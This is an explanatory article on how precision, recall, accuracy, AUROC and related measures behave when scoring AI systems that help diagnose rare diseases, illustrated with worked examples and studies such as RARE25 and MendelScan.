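# Precision, recall and accuracy in AI-assisted rare disease diagnosis

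## Rare diseases, diagnostic AI and the four possible outcomes

AI-assisted rare disease diagnosis is the use of computer systems to help doctors recognise diseases that each affect very few people. Such a system may search health records for undiagnosed people, propose diagnoses for a patient whose illness has puzzled several doctors, or sort through the results of a genetic test. Researchers score these systems by counting right and wrong answers in several ways. Recall is the share of people with a disease whom the system finds. Precision is the share of its positive answers that are right, and accuracy is the share of all its answers, positive and negative, that are right. The same system can do very well on one measure and very badly on another, mainly because each disease is so rare and there are thousands to choose from.

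### How rare, and how many

In the European Union, a disease counts as rare if it affects no more than 1 in 2,000 people. According to the European Commission's *Rare diseases*, one rare disease may affect a handful of patients in the EU and another as many as 245,000. Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues (2026), in *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition*, cite a threshold of 1 in 2,500 in Japan and one of 200,000 people nationwide in the United States. Because the American threshold is a fixed number of people, it becomes stricter as the population grows. Rare Diseases International, an alliance of patient groups, used the European figure in the definition it drew up with the World Health Organization.

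There is no definitive count of rare diseases. Orphanet, a catalogue that a team at the French research institute Inserm curates from the medical literature, listed 6,527 in July 2025, including one code for patients who remain undiagnosed after full investigation. To be listed, a disease needs a well-defined clinical picture and usually at least two unrelated patients in the literature. Orphanet lists subtypes separately, and including its 1,084 subtypes would bring the total to more than 7,600. The World Health Assembly's *Enfermedades raras* (2025), a resolution of the World Health Organization's governing body, gives more than 7,000, while Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, write of "well over 10,000". The count depends heavily on how diseases are separated from one another. It also changes over time. Between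 2020 and 2025, Orphanet added an average of 123 diseases a year and retired 44. This matters for scoring because such a catalogue often supplies a diagnostic system's label set, which is the full set of diagnoses the system can give.

Most rare diseases are far rarer than the legal ceiling. About 85% affect fewer than one person in a million, but together they are common. Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, added up prevalence figures and case reports for 3,585 diseases in Orphanet and estimated that 3.5–5.9% of the world's population, or 263 to 446 million people, has a rare disease at any given time. In a city of a million, a disease at the European ceiling would have 500 patients and most rare diseases would have one or none, but 35,000 to 59,000 residents would have a rare disease.

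The total is so large because of a fairly small group of diseases near the upper prevalence limit for a rare disease. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues found that 149 diseases, each affecting between 1 and 5 people in 10,000, account for roughly four fifths of all patients. If each of the 149 affected 2 people in 10,000, together they would affect about 3% of the population, before counting any of the other 3,400 or so diseases. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* (Malherbe, Odendaal and colleagues, 2026) found the same concentration, with 404 of 3,728 diseases accounting for 98% of patients. But it applied Orphanet's figures, worldwide or European where possible, to the South African population, so it is more a projection than an independent check.

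The world estimate leaves out rare cancers, infections and poisonings, and about a third of the remaining diseases had no usable prevalence figure. The source paper describes the estimate as conservative, and Lucano and colleagues cite a higher range of 329 to 624 million people.

About 72% of the diseases in Orphanet are genetic, which is why so much diagnostic work ends in a DNA test. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a 2026 review, puts the average delay before diagnosis at four to eight years.

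### Three jobs for diagnostic AI

Case-finding means searching many people's records for those who may have an undiagnosed disease. MendelScan, a British tool that its developers tested in Boardman-Pretty, Kumar and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding*, searches the coded part of general-practice records, where diagnoses, test results, medications and referrals each have a standard code. For each of 34 diseases, the developers and disease experts listed the codes that would count as signs of it. They added conditions, such as the age at which a problem began or how often it came back, and combined the signs into rules or weighted scores, so "AI" here includes a good deal of logic that people wrote by hand. When a record fits, the tool raises a flag, which signals that a clinician should review the person for that disease. The flag is not a diagnosis,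 and the clinician may decide not to act on it.

Other systems start from one patient who is already ill and list possible diagnoses, most likely first. Many need the symptoms in a standard vocabulary, usually the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), which has more than 13,000 terms for abnormalities found in human disease. *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases*, a 2025 paper on one such system, describes how "is-a" links connect the terms, so that a program can treat a specific abnormality as a type of a broader one. The HPO's maintainers also record which terms go with which disease. Gargano, Matentzoglu and colleagues (2023), in *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024*, count such records for over 8,100 rare diseases. Software can then compare a patient's terms with those of each disease and rank the diseases by how well they fit.

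Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and generate text in response to text, can also work directly from a doctor's notes. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, a system built around one of these models. It accepts free text, HPO terms, sequencing data or any mixture of these. The language model uses specialised programs to search the medical literature and databases of earlier cases, drafts hypotheses, then searches again for evidence that would confirm or refute them. If it rejects them all, it repeats the process. DeepRare then produces a ranked list of diagnoses, each with references that a doctor can look up.

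An exome test covers the protein-coding part of a patient's DNA, a genome test covers nearly all of it, and either can turn up hundreds of variants that might explain the illness. The program Exomiser ranks these variants. According to *A Phenotypic Paradigm for Cerebral Palsy Genetics*, a 2026 study that used it, Exomiser combines the match between the patient's HPO terms and known diseases with the variant's frequency, its predicted harm and the family's pattern of inheritance. *AI-Assisted WES Variant Interpretation in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, a 2026 review, points out that a damaging variant may be in a gene unrelated to the patient's illness, so predicted harm would not be enough by itself. Laboratories can also rerun the ranking on an old test, since a variant with no known link to disease five years ago may have one now.

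Prevalence, here the share of the people being tested who have the disease, differs enormously between these jobs. If a case-finding tool screens everyone at a general practice for one rare disease, at most about one in 2,000 people will have it, and for most rare diseases fewer than one in a million will. In DeepRare's tests, every patient had a rare disease, and the system only had to identify which of thousands it was. Prevalence among patients who reach sequencing is between these extremes, because a doctor already suspects a genetic cause but some of the patients will not have one. With Exomiser, the unit counted is also different, because it is a variant rather than a patient, and usually only one or two of a patient's hundreds of candidate variants cause the disease.

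Researchers' names for these tasks can hide the difference. In *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition*, Yan, Su and colleagues (2026) call the part of their system that ranks diseases "general-purpose disease screening", although the 9,290 patients in its benchmarks all had a rare disease. Another part answers yes or no for a single disease, and they tested it on idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. The patients in that test had either other lung diseases or suspected idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, so they did not resemble the general public either.

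### Counting right and wrong answers

In an imaginary group of 10,000 patients, 100 have a particular rare disease. A diagnostic system correctly flags 78 of them and misses 22. Among the 9,900 patients without the disease, it wrongly flags 644 and correctly leaves 9,256 unflagged.

| | Has the disease | Does not have the disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 78 true positives | 644 false positives | 722 |
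| **Not flagged** | 22 false negatives | 9,256 true negatives | 9,278 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence in this group is 1%, twenty times the European ceiling for a rare disease. A group of 10,000 people drawn from the general population would include about five patients at most. So the example fits a group that has already been narrowed down, for instance by symptoms or by referral to a specialist.

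Medicine and machine learning use the same names for the four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a person with the disease whom the system flags, and a false positive (FP) is a person without the disease whom it flags. A false negative (FN), or missed case, is a person with the disease whom the system does not flag. A true negative (TN) is a person without the disease whom the system does not flag. Statisticians call a grid of these four outcomes a contingency table, and machine-learning researchers call it a confusion matrix.

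Each basic measure is one part of the grid divided by another. The two fields often use different names for the same fraction, and papers on diagnostic AI use these names interchangeably.

| Machine-learning name | Medical name | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 78 / 100 = 78% |
| Precision | Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 78 / 722 = 10.8% |
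| True negative rate | Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 9,256 / 9,900 = 93.5% |
| Negative predictive value | Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | 9,256 / 9,278 = 99.8% |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 9,334 / 10,000 = 93.3% |

People often confuse recall and precision, which have the same numerator, the 78 true positives, but different denominators. Recall and specificity are each calculated within one column of the grid, among patients who have the disease or among those who don't. Precision and negative predictive value are each calculated within one row, among patients the system flagged or among those it didn't. Recall is the chance that the system flags someone who has the disease, which here is 78 out of 100. Precision is the chance that someone the system flags has the disease, which here is 78 out of 722, or about one in nine. Of the 9,278 people the system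 did not flag, 22 have the disease, or roughly 1 in 420.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) consider the two predictive values more clinically relevant than recall and specificity. The predictive values are conditional on the system's answer, which the doctor has. Recall and specificity are conditional on whether the patient has the disease, which nobody knows when the system gives its answer.

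In the table, "accuracy" means the share of all 10,000 answers that are right. Yang and colleagues, and in places Zhao and colleagues, also use the word for recall@1, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis came first on a ranked list. Unlike accuracy in the table, recall@1 does not involve true negatives.

Many systems produce a probability of disease rather than a yes or no, and somebody has to choose the decision threshold, the probability above which the system raises a flag or a clinician acts. (Machine-learning papers often use the term "classification threshold", and doctors often say "cut-off".) The example doesn't give a threshold because the grid shows only the results of applying it. If the system in the example works this way, lowering the threshold would add flags and never remove any. Some of the 22 missed patients might then be flagged, and so might some of the 9,256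 healthy ones. Recall could therefore only rise or stay the same, and specificity could only fall or stay the same.

Van Calster and colleagues give a real example, though not one of a rare disease. They examined the results of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, for 894 women who had joined a study between 2015 and 2019. Of these women, 434 had malignant tumours. At a threshold of 10%, the model put 578 women in the high-risk group, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour, and it missed 20. Its recall was therefore 95% and its precision 72%. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should come from medical reasoning about what each kind of error does to patients. The clinicians they cite on ADNEX would accept anything from 5% to 40%, which is below the 50% mark where malignancy becomes more likely than not.

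## Overall accuracy and other single scores under class imbalance

The system in the example gets 93.3% of its 10,000 answers right. A rule that flags nobody misses all 100 patients with the disease but is right about the other 9,900 people, so its accuracy is 99%. Under class imbalance, when some answers are much more common than others, a useless rule can be more accurate than a system that finds 78 of the 100 patients. This is called the accuracy paradox.

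### Accuracy and the rule that flags nobody

The system is correct for its true positives and true negatives (TP + TN). The rule that labels everyone disease-free is correct for everyone without the disease, which is the system's true negatives plus its false positives (TN + FP). Both totals include TN, so the system is more accurate than the rule only if TP is larger than FP. This means that more than half of the people it flags must have the disease, which is a precision above 50%.

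The example system has 78 true positives and 644 false positives, so it loses easily. To win while still finding 78 patients, it would need fewer than 78 false positives among 9,900 healthy people, or a specificity above 99.2%. For a disease at the European ceiling of 1 in 2,000, a system screening the general population would need a specificity of about 99.95% even if it found every patient. (The next section explains why precision falls so far when a disease is rare.)

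The paradox weakens when the two groups are similar in size. In the ADNEX data on ovarian tumours, 49% of the women had a malignant tumour. Calling every tumour benign would be correct for 51% of the women, while ADNEX at a threshold of 10% was correct for 79%.

Accuracy is 1 − (FP + FN) / everyone, so a missed case and a false positive lower it by the same amount. The system's 666 errors therefore look worse than the rule's 100, although all 100 of the rule's errors are missed patients. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) argues that choosing the most accurate system is the same as choosing the least harmful one, assuming both errors do equal harm. The assumption fails in its example of prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer may lead to death and a false positive to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction.

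Flores and colleagues accept accuracy as a meaningful measure when the two kinds of error are about equally harmful, prevalence is stable and the people concerned agree on the trade-off. A clinic would come close to meeting these conditions if it had to distinguish two diseases it sees about equally often, and either mix-up delayed treatment by about the same amount. Case-finding for a rare disease usually violates at least the first condition.

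High accuracy is still easy to report. In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) describe RARE25, a competition they ran in 2025 to find early neoplasia (abnormal growth that is or may become cancer) in images of the oesophagus. One team, SAINTS, reported an accuracy of 97.25% on images it had held back from training. Its other scores are consistent with a set of 619 images, 32 of them with neoplasia, in which the model found 21 and raised 6 false positives. Calling every image normal would have given an accuracy of 94.8% on such a set. The model beat that figure, as its precision of 78% implies, but by less than three percentage points, and it missed about a third of the neoplasias.

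A detector can also have high accuracy but very poor precision. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) reviews a system for spotting blood samples that carry the wrong patient's name, tested mostly on children's samples. Its overall accuracy was high, but when its developers simulated a realistically low rate of mislabelling, its precision ranged from 1% to 67% depending on the threshold.

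Machine-learning researchers still use accuracy more than any other measure. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to extract the performance measures used in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At the two conferences not devoted to health, more than half of the papers that scored yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy. But at the health conference, the most common measure was AUROC, which summarises a system's results over all possible thresholds.

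### Balanced accuracy, F-scores and the Matthews coefficient

Several other scores also reduce the grid of four outcomes to one number, and their inventors meant them to cope better with unequal groups.

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of recall and specificity. In the example, these are 78% and 93.5%, so balanced accuracy is 85.7%. Flagging nobody and flagging everybody both score 50%, which removes the paradox. But the 100 patients now count for as much as the 9,900 healthy people. Suppose a second system has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Its balanced accuracy is 90%, higher than the first system's, but it raises 990 false positives instead of 644 and its precision is only 8.3%. Whether finding 12 more patients is worth 346 more false positives is a medical question, but ranking the systems by balanced accuracy settles it by giving the two groups equal weight. Jaspers and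 colleagues similarly object that a false positive rate that looks small in balanced accuracy can still mean an unmanageable number of false alarms.

**F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller number. The ordinary average of 10.8% and 78% is 44%, but F1 is only 0.19. It can also be written as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which does not include true negatives. If 90,000 more healthy people joined the group and the system correctly flagged none of them, its accuracy would rise to 99.3% but its F1 would not change. F1 also depends on which answer counts as positive, and the same grid would give an F1 of 0.97 if that answer were "healthy".

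**F2** is a version of F1 that gives recall more weight. Its formula is 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP), so each missed case adds four times as much to the denominator as a false positive. The example system has an F2 of 0.35, which is higher than its F1 because its recall is much higher than its precision.

The **Matthews correlation coefficient** (MCC) is the ordinary statistical correlation between the system's answers and the truth, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. Its formula uses all four outcomes:

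MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

For the example, the MCC is 0.27. This is the square root of the product of recall + specificity − 1 (0.71) and precision + negative predictive value − 1 (0.11). A high MCC therefore requires good results among both sick and healthy people, and among both flagged and unflagged people. However, an MCC of 0.27 has no direct meaning for a doctor or a patient, unlike a precision of 10.8%.

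*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) compares these scores on two toy datasets of 20 items, one with 10 positives and the other with 5. With recall and specificity at 60% in both, accuracy also stayed at 60%, while precision fell from 60% to 33%, F1 from 0.60 to 0.43 and MCC from 0.20 to 0.17. Imbalance therefore does affect MCC, but in this example it affected MCC much less than F1.

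The last column below shows how each score trades missed patients against false positives. It gives the number of extra false positives that would cancel the gain from finding one more patient, starting from the example grid.

| Score | Example system | Rule that flags nobody | False positives that cancel one more found case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.3% | 99% | 1 |
| F1 | 0.19 | 0 | about 9.5 |
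| F2 | 0.35 | 0 | about 13 |
| MCC | 0.27 | undefined (0 / 0) | about 17 |
| Balanced accuracy | 85.7% | 50% | 99 |

None of these exchange rates is based on medical considerations. For accuracy, the rate is always 1. For balanced accuracy, it is the number of healthy people per patient, so a missed case automatically counts for more when the disease is rarer, however mild the disease is. For F1, it is 2 / F1 − 1, so the worse a system already does, the more false positives it takes to offset one more detected case. The rates for F2 and MCC also change with the system's results. With net benefit, by contrast, somebody has to choose the rate openly, as a later section explains.

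Van Calster and colleagues also object that none of these scores is "proper" at every threshold. A measure is proper if, on average, no wrong set of probabilities can score better than the correct probabilities. Accuracy is proper only at a threshold of 50%, and balanced accuracy and F1 only when the threshold equals the prevalence. Doctors rarely have a medical reason to choose either threshold.

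The women studied had 23% more malignant tumours than the ADNEX model's probabilities implied. When the probabilities were adjusted to fit, recall at the same 10% threshold improved, but specificity and precision fell, and accuracy, F1 and MCC became markedly worse. A developer who relied on these last three scores would have rejected the better probabilities. The journal version of the paper, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), covers 32 measures and reports that only F1 fails both of its tests. The second test is whether a measure either reflects purely statistical performance or properly accounts for the consequences of errors.

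### The ROC and precision-recall curves

All the scores so far depend on one threshold. If a system gives each person a probability or other score, researchers can try every threshold and plot the results as a curve.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of healthy people whom the system flags (1 − specificity). The example grid gives one point on this curve, with a false positive rate of 6.5% and a recall of 78%. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it. It is 1 for a perfect system and 0.5 for random guessing.

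The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. The example grid gives one point on the curve, with a recall of 78% and a precision of 10.8%. The area under the curve is called AUPRC, and researchers often calculate it as average precision. They rank people from the highest score to the lowest, note the precision at each true case, and average those figures. As Saito and Rehmsmeier point out, random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, which is 0.01 in the example, whereas it always gives an AUROC of 0.5.

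Average precision and AUROC can differ widely for the same ranking. Suppose 3 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a system ranks them 1st, 4th and 10th. Precision at those ranks is 1 out of 1, 2 out of 4 and 3 out of 10, so average precision is 0.60. But the system ranks the healthy person above the sick one in only 9 of the 2,991 possible pairs of a sick and a healthy person, so its AUROC is 0.997.

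*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (Altman, 2026) reports a similar gap in a real system. Altman trained a detector to find the electrical pattern of Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, a heart condition present from birth, in public collections of German and Chinese heart tracings. On 6,713 tracings it had not seen, the detector had an AUROC of 0.950 and an average precision of 0.595. That average precision is far above the 0.002 that random guessing would give, but it is uncertain because only 14 of the tracings had the pattern and each accounts for a fourteenth of the average.

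### Which area to use when positives are few

The usual advice is to prefer the precision-recall curve to the ROC curve when positives are few, because a large healthy group keeps the false positive rate low even when many flags are wrong. Suppose a system in the example population finds 78 patients with 22 false positives. If it then raises 99 more false positives, its false positive rate goes from 0.2% to 1.2%, which is hard to see on a ROC plot, but its precision falls by half, from 78% to 39%. Saito and Rehmsmeier conclude that ROC plots can mislead readers who take a high specificity to mean that most flags are right. Ozenne, Subtil and Maucort-Boulch (2015), in *The precision: recall curve*, used simulated biomarkers to make the same case for rare diseases. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing measures, repeats the advice, and Altman chose average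 precision as the main measure because it is more sensitive to the top of the list, where a screening tool operates.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, think this advice rests on a misunderstanding. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on datasets of 10,000 items, with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives, and ran each combination 1,000 times. Each classifier's AUROC stayed the same whatever the imbalance, so the scarcity of positives did not inflate it. AUPRC changed drastically, although the classifiers had not. Subtracting the random baseline from AUPRC, or dividing AUPRC by it, did not remove the effect, because the size of the change depends on the classifier.

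Prevalence was 0.32% in Altman's German collection and 0.16% in the Chinese one, so Altman warns that average precision is not comparable between them. An AUPRC of 0.6 may be a much greater achievement in a rare disease study with lower prevalence.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, go further and show mathematically what separates the two areas. Their first theorem expresses both in terms of the false positive rate. Take the score of each person with the disease as a threshold t, and average over all those people:

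AUROC = 1 − average of [FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [FPR(t) / share of everyone scoring above t]

The only difference that depends on the system is the division by the share of people above the threshold. That share is tiny near the top of the list, so a false positive there counts for much more than one further down, where the share is larger.

The second theorem applies this to single mistakes, defined as a healthy person ranked immediately above a sick one. Correcting any such mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, but it raises AUPRC more if the mistake is higher on the list. In the example of three patients among 1,000, moving the second patient from 4th to 3rd place raises average precision by 0.056, while moving the third patient from 10th to 9th raises it by 0.011. Each move raises AUROC by 1/2,991. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between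 AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter to the user, not on class imbalance alone.

Their third theorem concerns fairness. Suppose a dataset combines two groups, and the disease is much rarer in one. If the system's probabilities are correct for the lower-prevalence group, then as prevalence there approaches zero, the correction that would most increase AUPRC almost certainly lies entirely within the other group. A developer who selects models by AUPRC may therefore improve the system mainly for the group in which the disease is more common. McDermott and colleagues simulated this with groups at 5% and 1% prevalence. Selecting by AUPRC favoured the 5% group, and in the more realistic of two procedures it worsened the ranking within the 1% group, while selecting by AUROC improved both. The evidence from four public datasets is weaker, with mixed results where the groups had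 similar prevalence and clearer signs of the predicted bias as the difference in prevalence grew.

They also looked into how the usual advice had spread. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and 135 of the other 257 cited only papers that had not made it. The paper cited most often had argued that the precision-recall *curve* could be more informative, not that the area under it was a better score.

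That distinction resolves part of the dispute. Saito and Rehmsmeier are mainly concerned with what readers will conclude from a plot. McDermott and colleagues accept that a high AUROC can mislead readers, but they are asking which of two systems a developer should keep. A developer can consistently select a system by AUROC and then report its precision, so that nobody takes an AUROC of 0.95 to mean that most flags are right.

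McDermott and colleagues and Altman still disagree about which part of the list matters. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for early screening for serious illnesses such as cancer. Missing a case is a serious error there, so the threshold will be low, and who is missed depends on mistakes far down the list. They recommend AUPRC where false positives are the more serious error and fairness between groups is not at stake, as when chemists choose a few molecules for expensive experiments. Altman is also writing about screening but cares most about the top of the list.

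Both can be right, depending on how many people someone will review. If a general practice can check only 50 of 10,000 records, it will miss a patient whether they are ranked 3,000th or 2,000th. Yet moving that patient up past 1,000 healthy people raises AUROC as much as moving ten patients up past 100 healthy people each, which might put all ten in the first 50. For this practice, AUPRC would be a better measure than AUROC, and the number of patients among the first 50 would be better than either. Flores and colleagues recommend measures like this last one when the number of people who can be reviewed is fixed and known in advance.

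Richardson and colleagues suggest the partial AUROC as a compromise. It covers only the part of the curve with a low false positive rate, for instance up to 10%. In their simulations, it distinguished two classifiers that had the same full AUROC but differed at the top of the list, and it stayed constant as imbalance changed. However, even a 10% limit is high for a rare disease, since it would allow 990 false positives in the example population.

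AUROC also carries an implicit assumption about how much each type of error matters. Flores and colleagues, drawing on work by David Hand, show that it amounts to an average over many thresholds, with weights that depend on the system's own scores. Two systems may therefore be evaluated under different trade-offs between missed cases and false positives. AUROC does treat every ranking mistake alike, which is why McDermott and colleagues call it impartial, but that doesn't mean it gives equal weight to equal harms.

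Van Calster and colleagues avoid much of the dispute by using AUROC only to measure discrimination, which is how well a system separates people with the disease from people without it. They see no grounds for calling it misleading for that purpose, but they also hold that no AUROC is high enough to show that a system is useful. Discrimination depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91 and its AUPRC at 0.89, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery.

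They object that AUPRC mixes discrimination with usefulness. It depends on prevalence, so it is not a pure measure of discrimination, and it does not directly account for true negatives or the costs of errors, so it does not measure usefulness either. They recommend reporting AUROC with a plot comparing predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, a plot of the probabilities given to people with and without the disease, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit. They would allow precision and recall as descriptive additions. They make no claim about tasks where true negatives are hard to define, such as marking lesions on a scan.

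Other researchers report both areas. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses AUROC to measure how well a model ranks patients and average precision to measure how well it concentrates true cases among its most confident predictions. Reporting both is reasonable as long as readers also learn the prevalence. The two scores still don't show how many people a clinic would have to review, and the way researchers choose their test patients can make that number hard to estimate. Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, warn that an AUROC from a study that recruited known patients and healthy controls separately does not determine the precision or workload of screening a population.

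### The measures in the RARE25 challenge

The organisers of RARE25, a competition on Barrett's oesophagus, had to settle these questions. Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the lower oesophagus that raises the risk of cancer. It is not legally a rare disease, but patients have regular endoscopies and very few of the images show neoplasia, so the problem for a detector is similar.

Jaspers and colleagues gave the teams 3,095 training images from two Dutch hospitals, 158 of them with neoplasia. They kept back a test set of 23,176 images without neoplasia and 3,232 with it. About one in eight test images therefore showed neoplasia, far more than in practice, so they also scored each system on 1,000 resampled versions of the test set. Each version kept all the images without neoplasia and drew one with neoplasia for every 100 without, giving a prevalence of about 1%, close to that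 of the example population.

They chose precision at 90% recall as the main measure. Each system's threshold is set so that it finds 90% of the neoplasias, and its score is the share of the images it flags that do show neoplasia. They also reported AUROC and AUPRC, but rejected accuracy because it mostly reflects performance on the normal images.

Eleven teams completed the test. The winner, IMSY from the German Cancer Research Center, combined 40 models. On the full test set, it reached an AUROC of 0.920 and a precision of 32% at 90% recall. On the resampled sets, its median precision at the same recall was only 3.5%, and no team's median reached 4%. At 3.5% precision, a model flags about 28 normal images for every neoplasia it finds.

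These figures also allow a rough calculation of accuracy. At 1% prevalence, a system with 90% recall and 3.5% precision would wrongly flag about a quarter of the normal images, giving an accuracy of about 75%. A system that called every image normal would have an accuracy of 99%.

The choice of measure also affected the ranking. IMSY came first in 60% of the resampled sets on precision at 90% recall, and in about the same share on AUROC. On AUPRC, a team from the University of Tokyo came first in 58% of the sets and a Korean team, MEDAI, in 40%. One would expect this pattern from McDermott and colleagues' second theorem if those two teams were better at ranking the most obvious neoplasias and IMSY was better at ranking the difficult ones further down. Jaspers and colleagues did not test that explanation.

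The Tokyo team's results also show that a high AUROC on a developer's own data may not hold on other data. The system averaged an AUROC of 0.946 in the team's internal tests but scored 0.771 on the organisers' separate development images, where its precision was 1.1% at 90% recall.

Precision at 90% recall is much easier to interpret than either area, since it translates directly into false alarms per neoplasia found. Its weakness is the fixed recall target. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the seemingly sensible demand for at least 90% recall has no basis in decision theory, because the threshold needed to meet it depends on the system and on prevalence. One system might reach 90% recall by flagging 5% of the images and another by flagging 50%, and a doctor who accepts the first might well prefer a lower recall from the second.

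## Precision and prevalence: why most flags can be false

In RARE25, the winning system's precision fell from 32% to about 3.5% when the organisers made neoplasia rarer among the test images, although the system had not changed. Precision depends on the group being screened as well as the system, so a figure from one group can be badly wrong for another.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose a system screens N people, and a share p of them have the disease. The system flags some of the N × p people who have it, and that share is its recall. It also wrongly flags some of the N × (1 − p) people who don't have it, and that share is 1 − specificity. Dividing the true positives by all the flags gives precision, and N cancels:

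Precision = (recall × p) / [recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, applied to a flag. For the imaginary 10,000 patients, 1% of whom had the disease, it gives 0.0078 / (0.0078 + 0.0644), or 10.8%, as before. It also roughly reproduces the drop in precision in RARE25. The winner must have flagged about 27% of the normal images to have 32% precision at 90% recall on the full test set. At that rate, the formula gives a precision of 3.3% on the resampled sets, compared with the 3.5% the organisers measured.

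The table below keeps the example system's recall at 78% and its specificity at 93.5%, and changes only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Precision | False positives per true positive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 0.1 |
| 24% | 79% | 0.3 |
| 5% | 39% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 11% | 8 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.6% | 167 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.02% | about 4,200 |

Holding recall and specificity fixed is a simplification. Patients with the disease tend to have an earlier and milder form in general practice than in a specialist clinic, and patients without it tend to have fewer symptoms that resemble it. Both rates may change when a tool moves from one setting to the other.

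A tool that screens the general population for one rare disease needs a far higher specificity than 93.5%. Suppose the disease affects 1 in 50,000 people and the tool has a recall of 3.8% and a specificity of 99.9966%. In a population of a million, 20 people have the disease, and the tool finds 0.76 of them on average. It also flags 0.0034% of the other 999,980 people, which is 34 false positives. Its precision is therefore 0.76 / 34.76, or about 2%.

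Even if the tool had perfect recall, finding all 20 patients while still raising 34 false positives, its precision would be 37%, so most of its flags would be false.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The chance that a flagged person has the disease and the chance that they don't have the same denominator in Bayes' rule, so dividing one by the other removes it:

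Odds of disease after a flag = [p / (1 − p)] × [recall / (1 − specificity)]

The first bracket is the odds of disease before the flag. The second is the positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the system flags people with the disease than people without it. It measures the strength of the evidence in a flag and doesn't involve prevalence.

For the example system, the likelihood ratio is 78% / 6.5%, or 12. A flag therefore changes the odds of disease from 1 to 99 to 12 to 99, which is again a probability of 10.8%. For the tool that looks for a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 50,000, the ratio is 3.8% / 0.0034%, or about 1,100. Its flags are nearly a hundred times stronger as evidence, but they raise the odds from 1 to 49,999 to only about 1 to 45. For half of the flags to be right, the likelihood ratio has to equal the initial odds against the disease, which are 99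 at a prevalence of 1%, 1,999 at the European ceiling for a rare disease and 49,999 at a prevalence of 1 in 50,000.

The negative likelihood ratio, (1 − recall) / specificity, does the same for a person whom the system does not flag. It is 0.24 for the example system, so a patient's risk falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 420. For the tool with 3.8% recall it is 0.96, and the risk falls only from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 52,000, so the absence of a flag from that tool should not reassure a doctor.

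Likelihood ratios also multiply if the pieces of evidence are independent. If a flag left the odds of disease at 1 to 45, a positive follow-up test with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise them to 100 to 45, or a probability of 69%. The same test given to everyone in the population would have a precision of only 0.2%. A flag with 2% precision can therefore be worth using to choose people for review, as long as the review is cheap and does little harm.

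### MendelScan's 42 algorithms

The recall and specificity in the 1-in-50,000 example are medians from Boardman-Pretty and colleagues, who tested MendelScan, the British tool that searches general-practice records. Mendelian, the company that makes it, ran the study and employs most of the authors. They tested 42 algorithms for 34 diseases on records from a research database of 24 million patients. The cases were all 39,655 patients with a diagnostic code for one of the diseases, and the controls were two million randomly chosen patients.

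| Measure | Median algorithm | Middle half of the algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 3.8% | 1.2–12.6% |
| Specificity | 99.9966% | 99.9925–99.9988% |
| Precision, using published prevalence | 3.1% | 0.7–14.6% |
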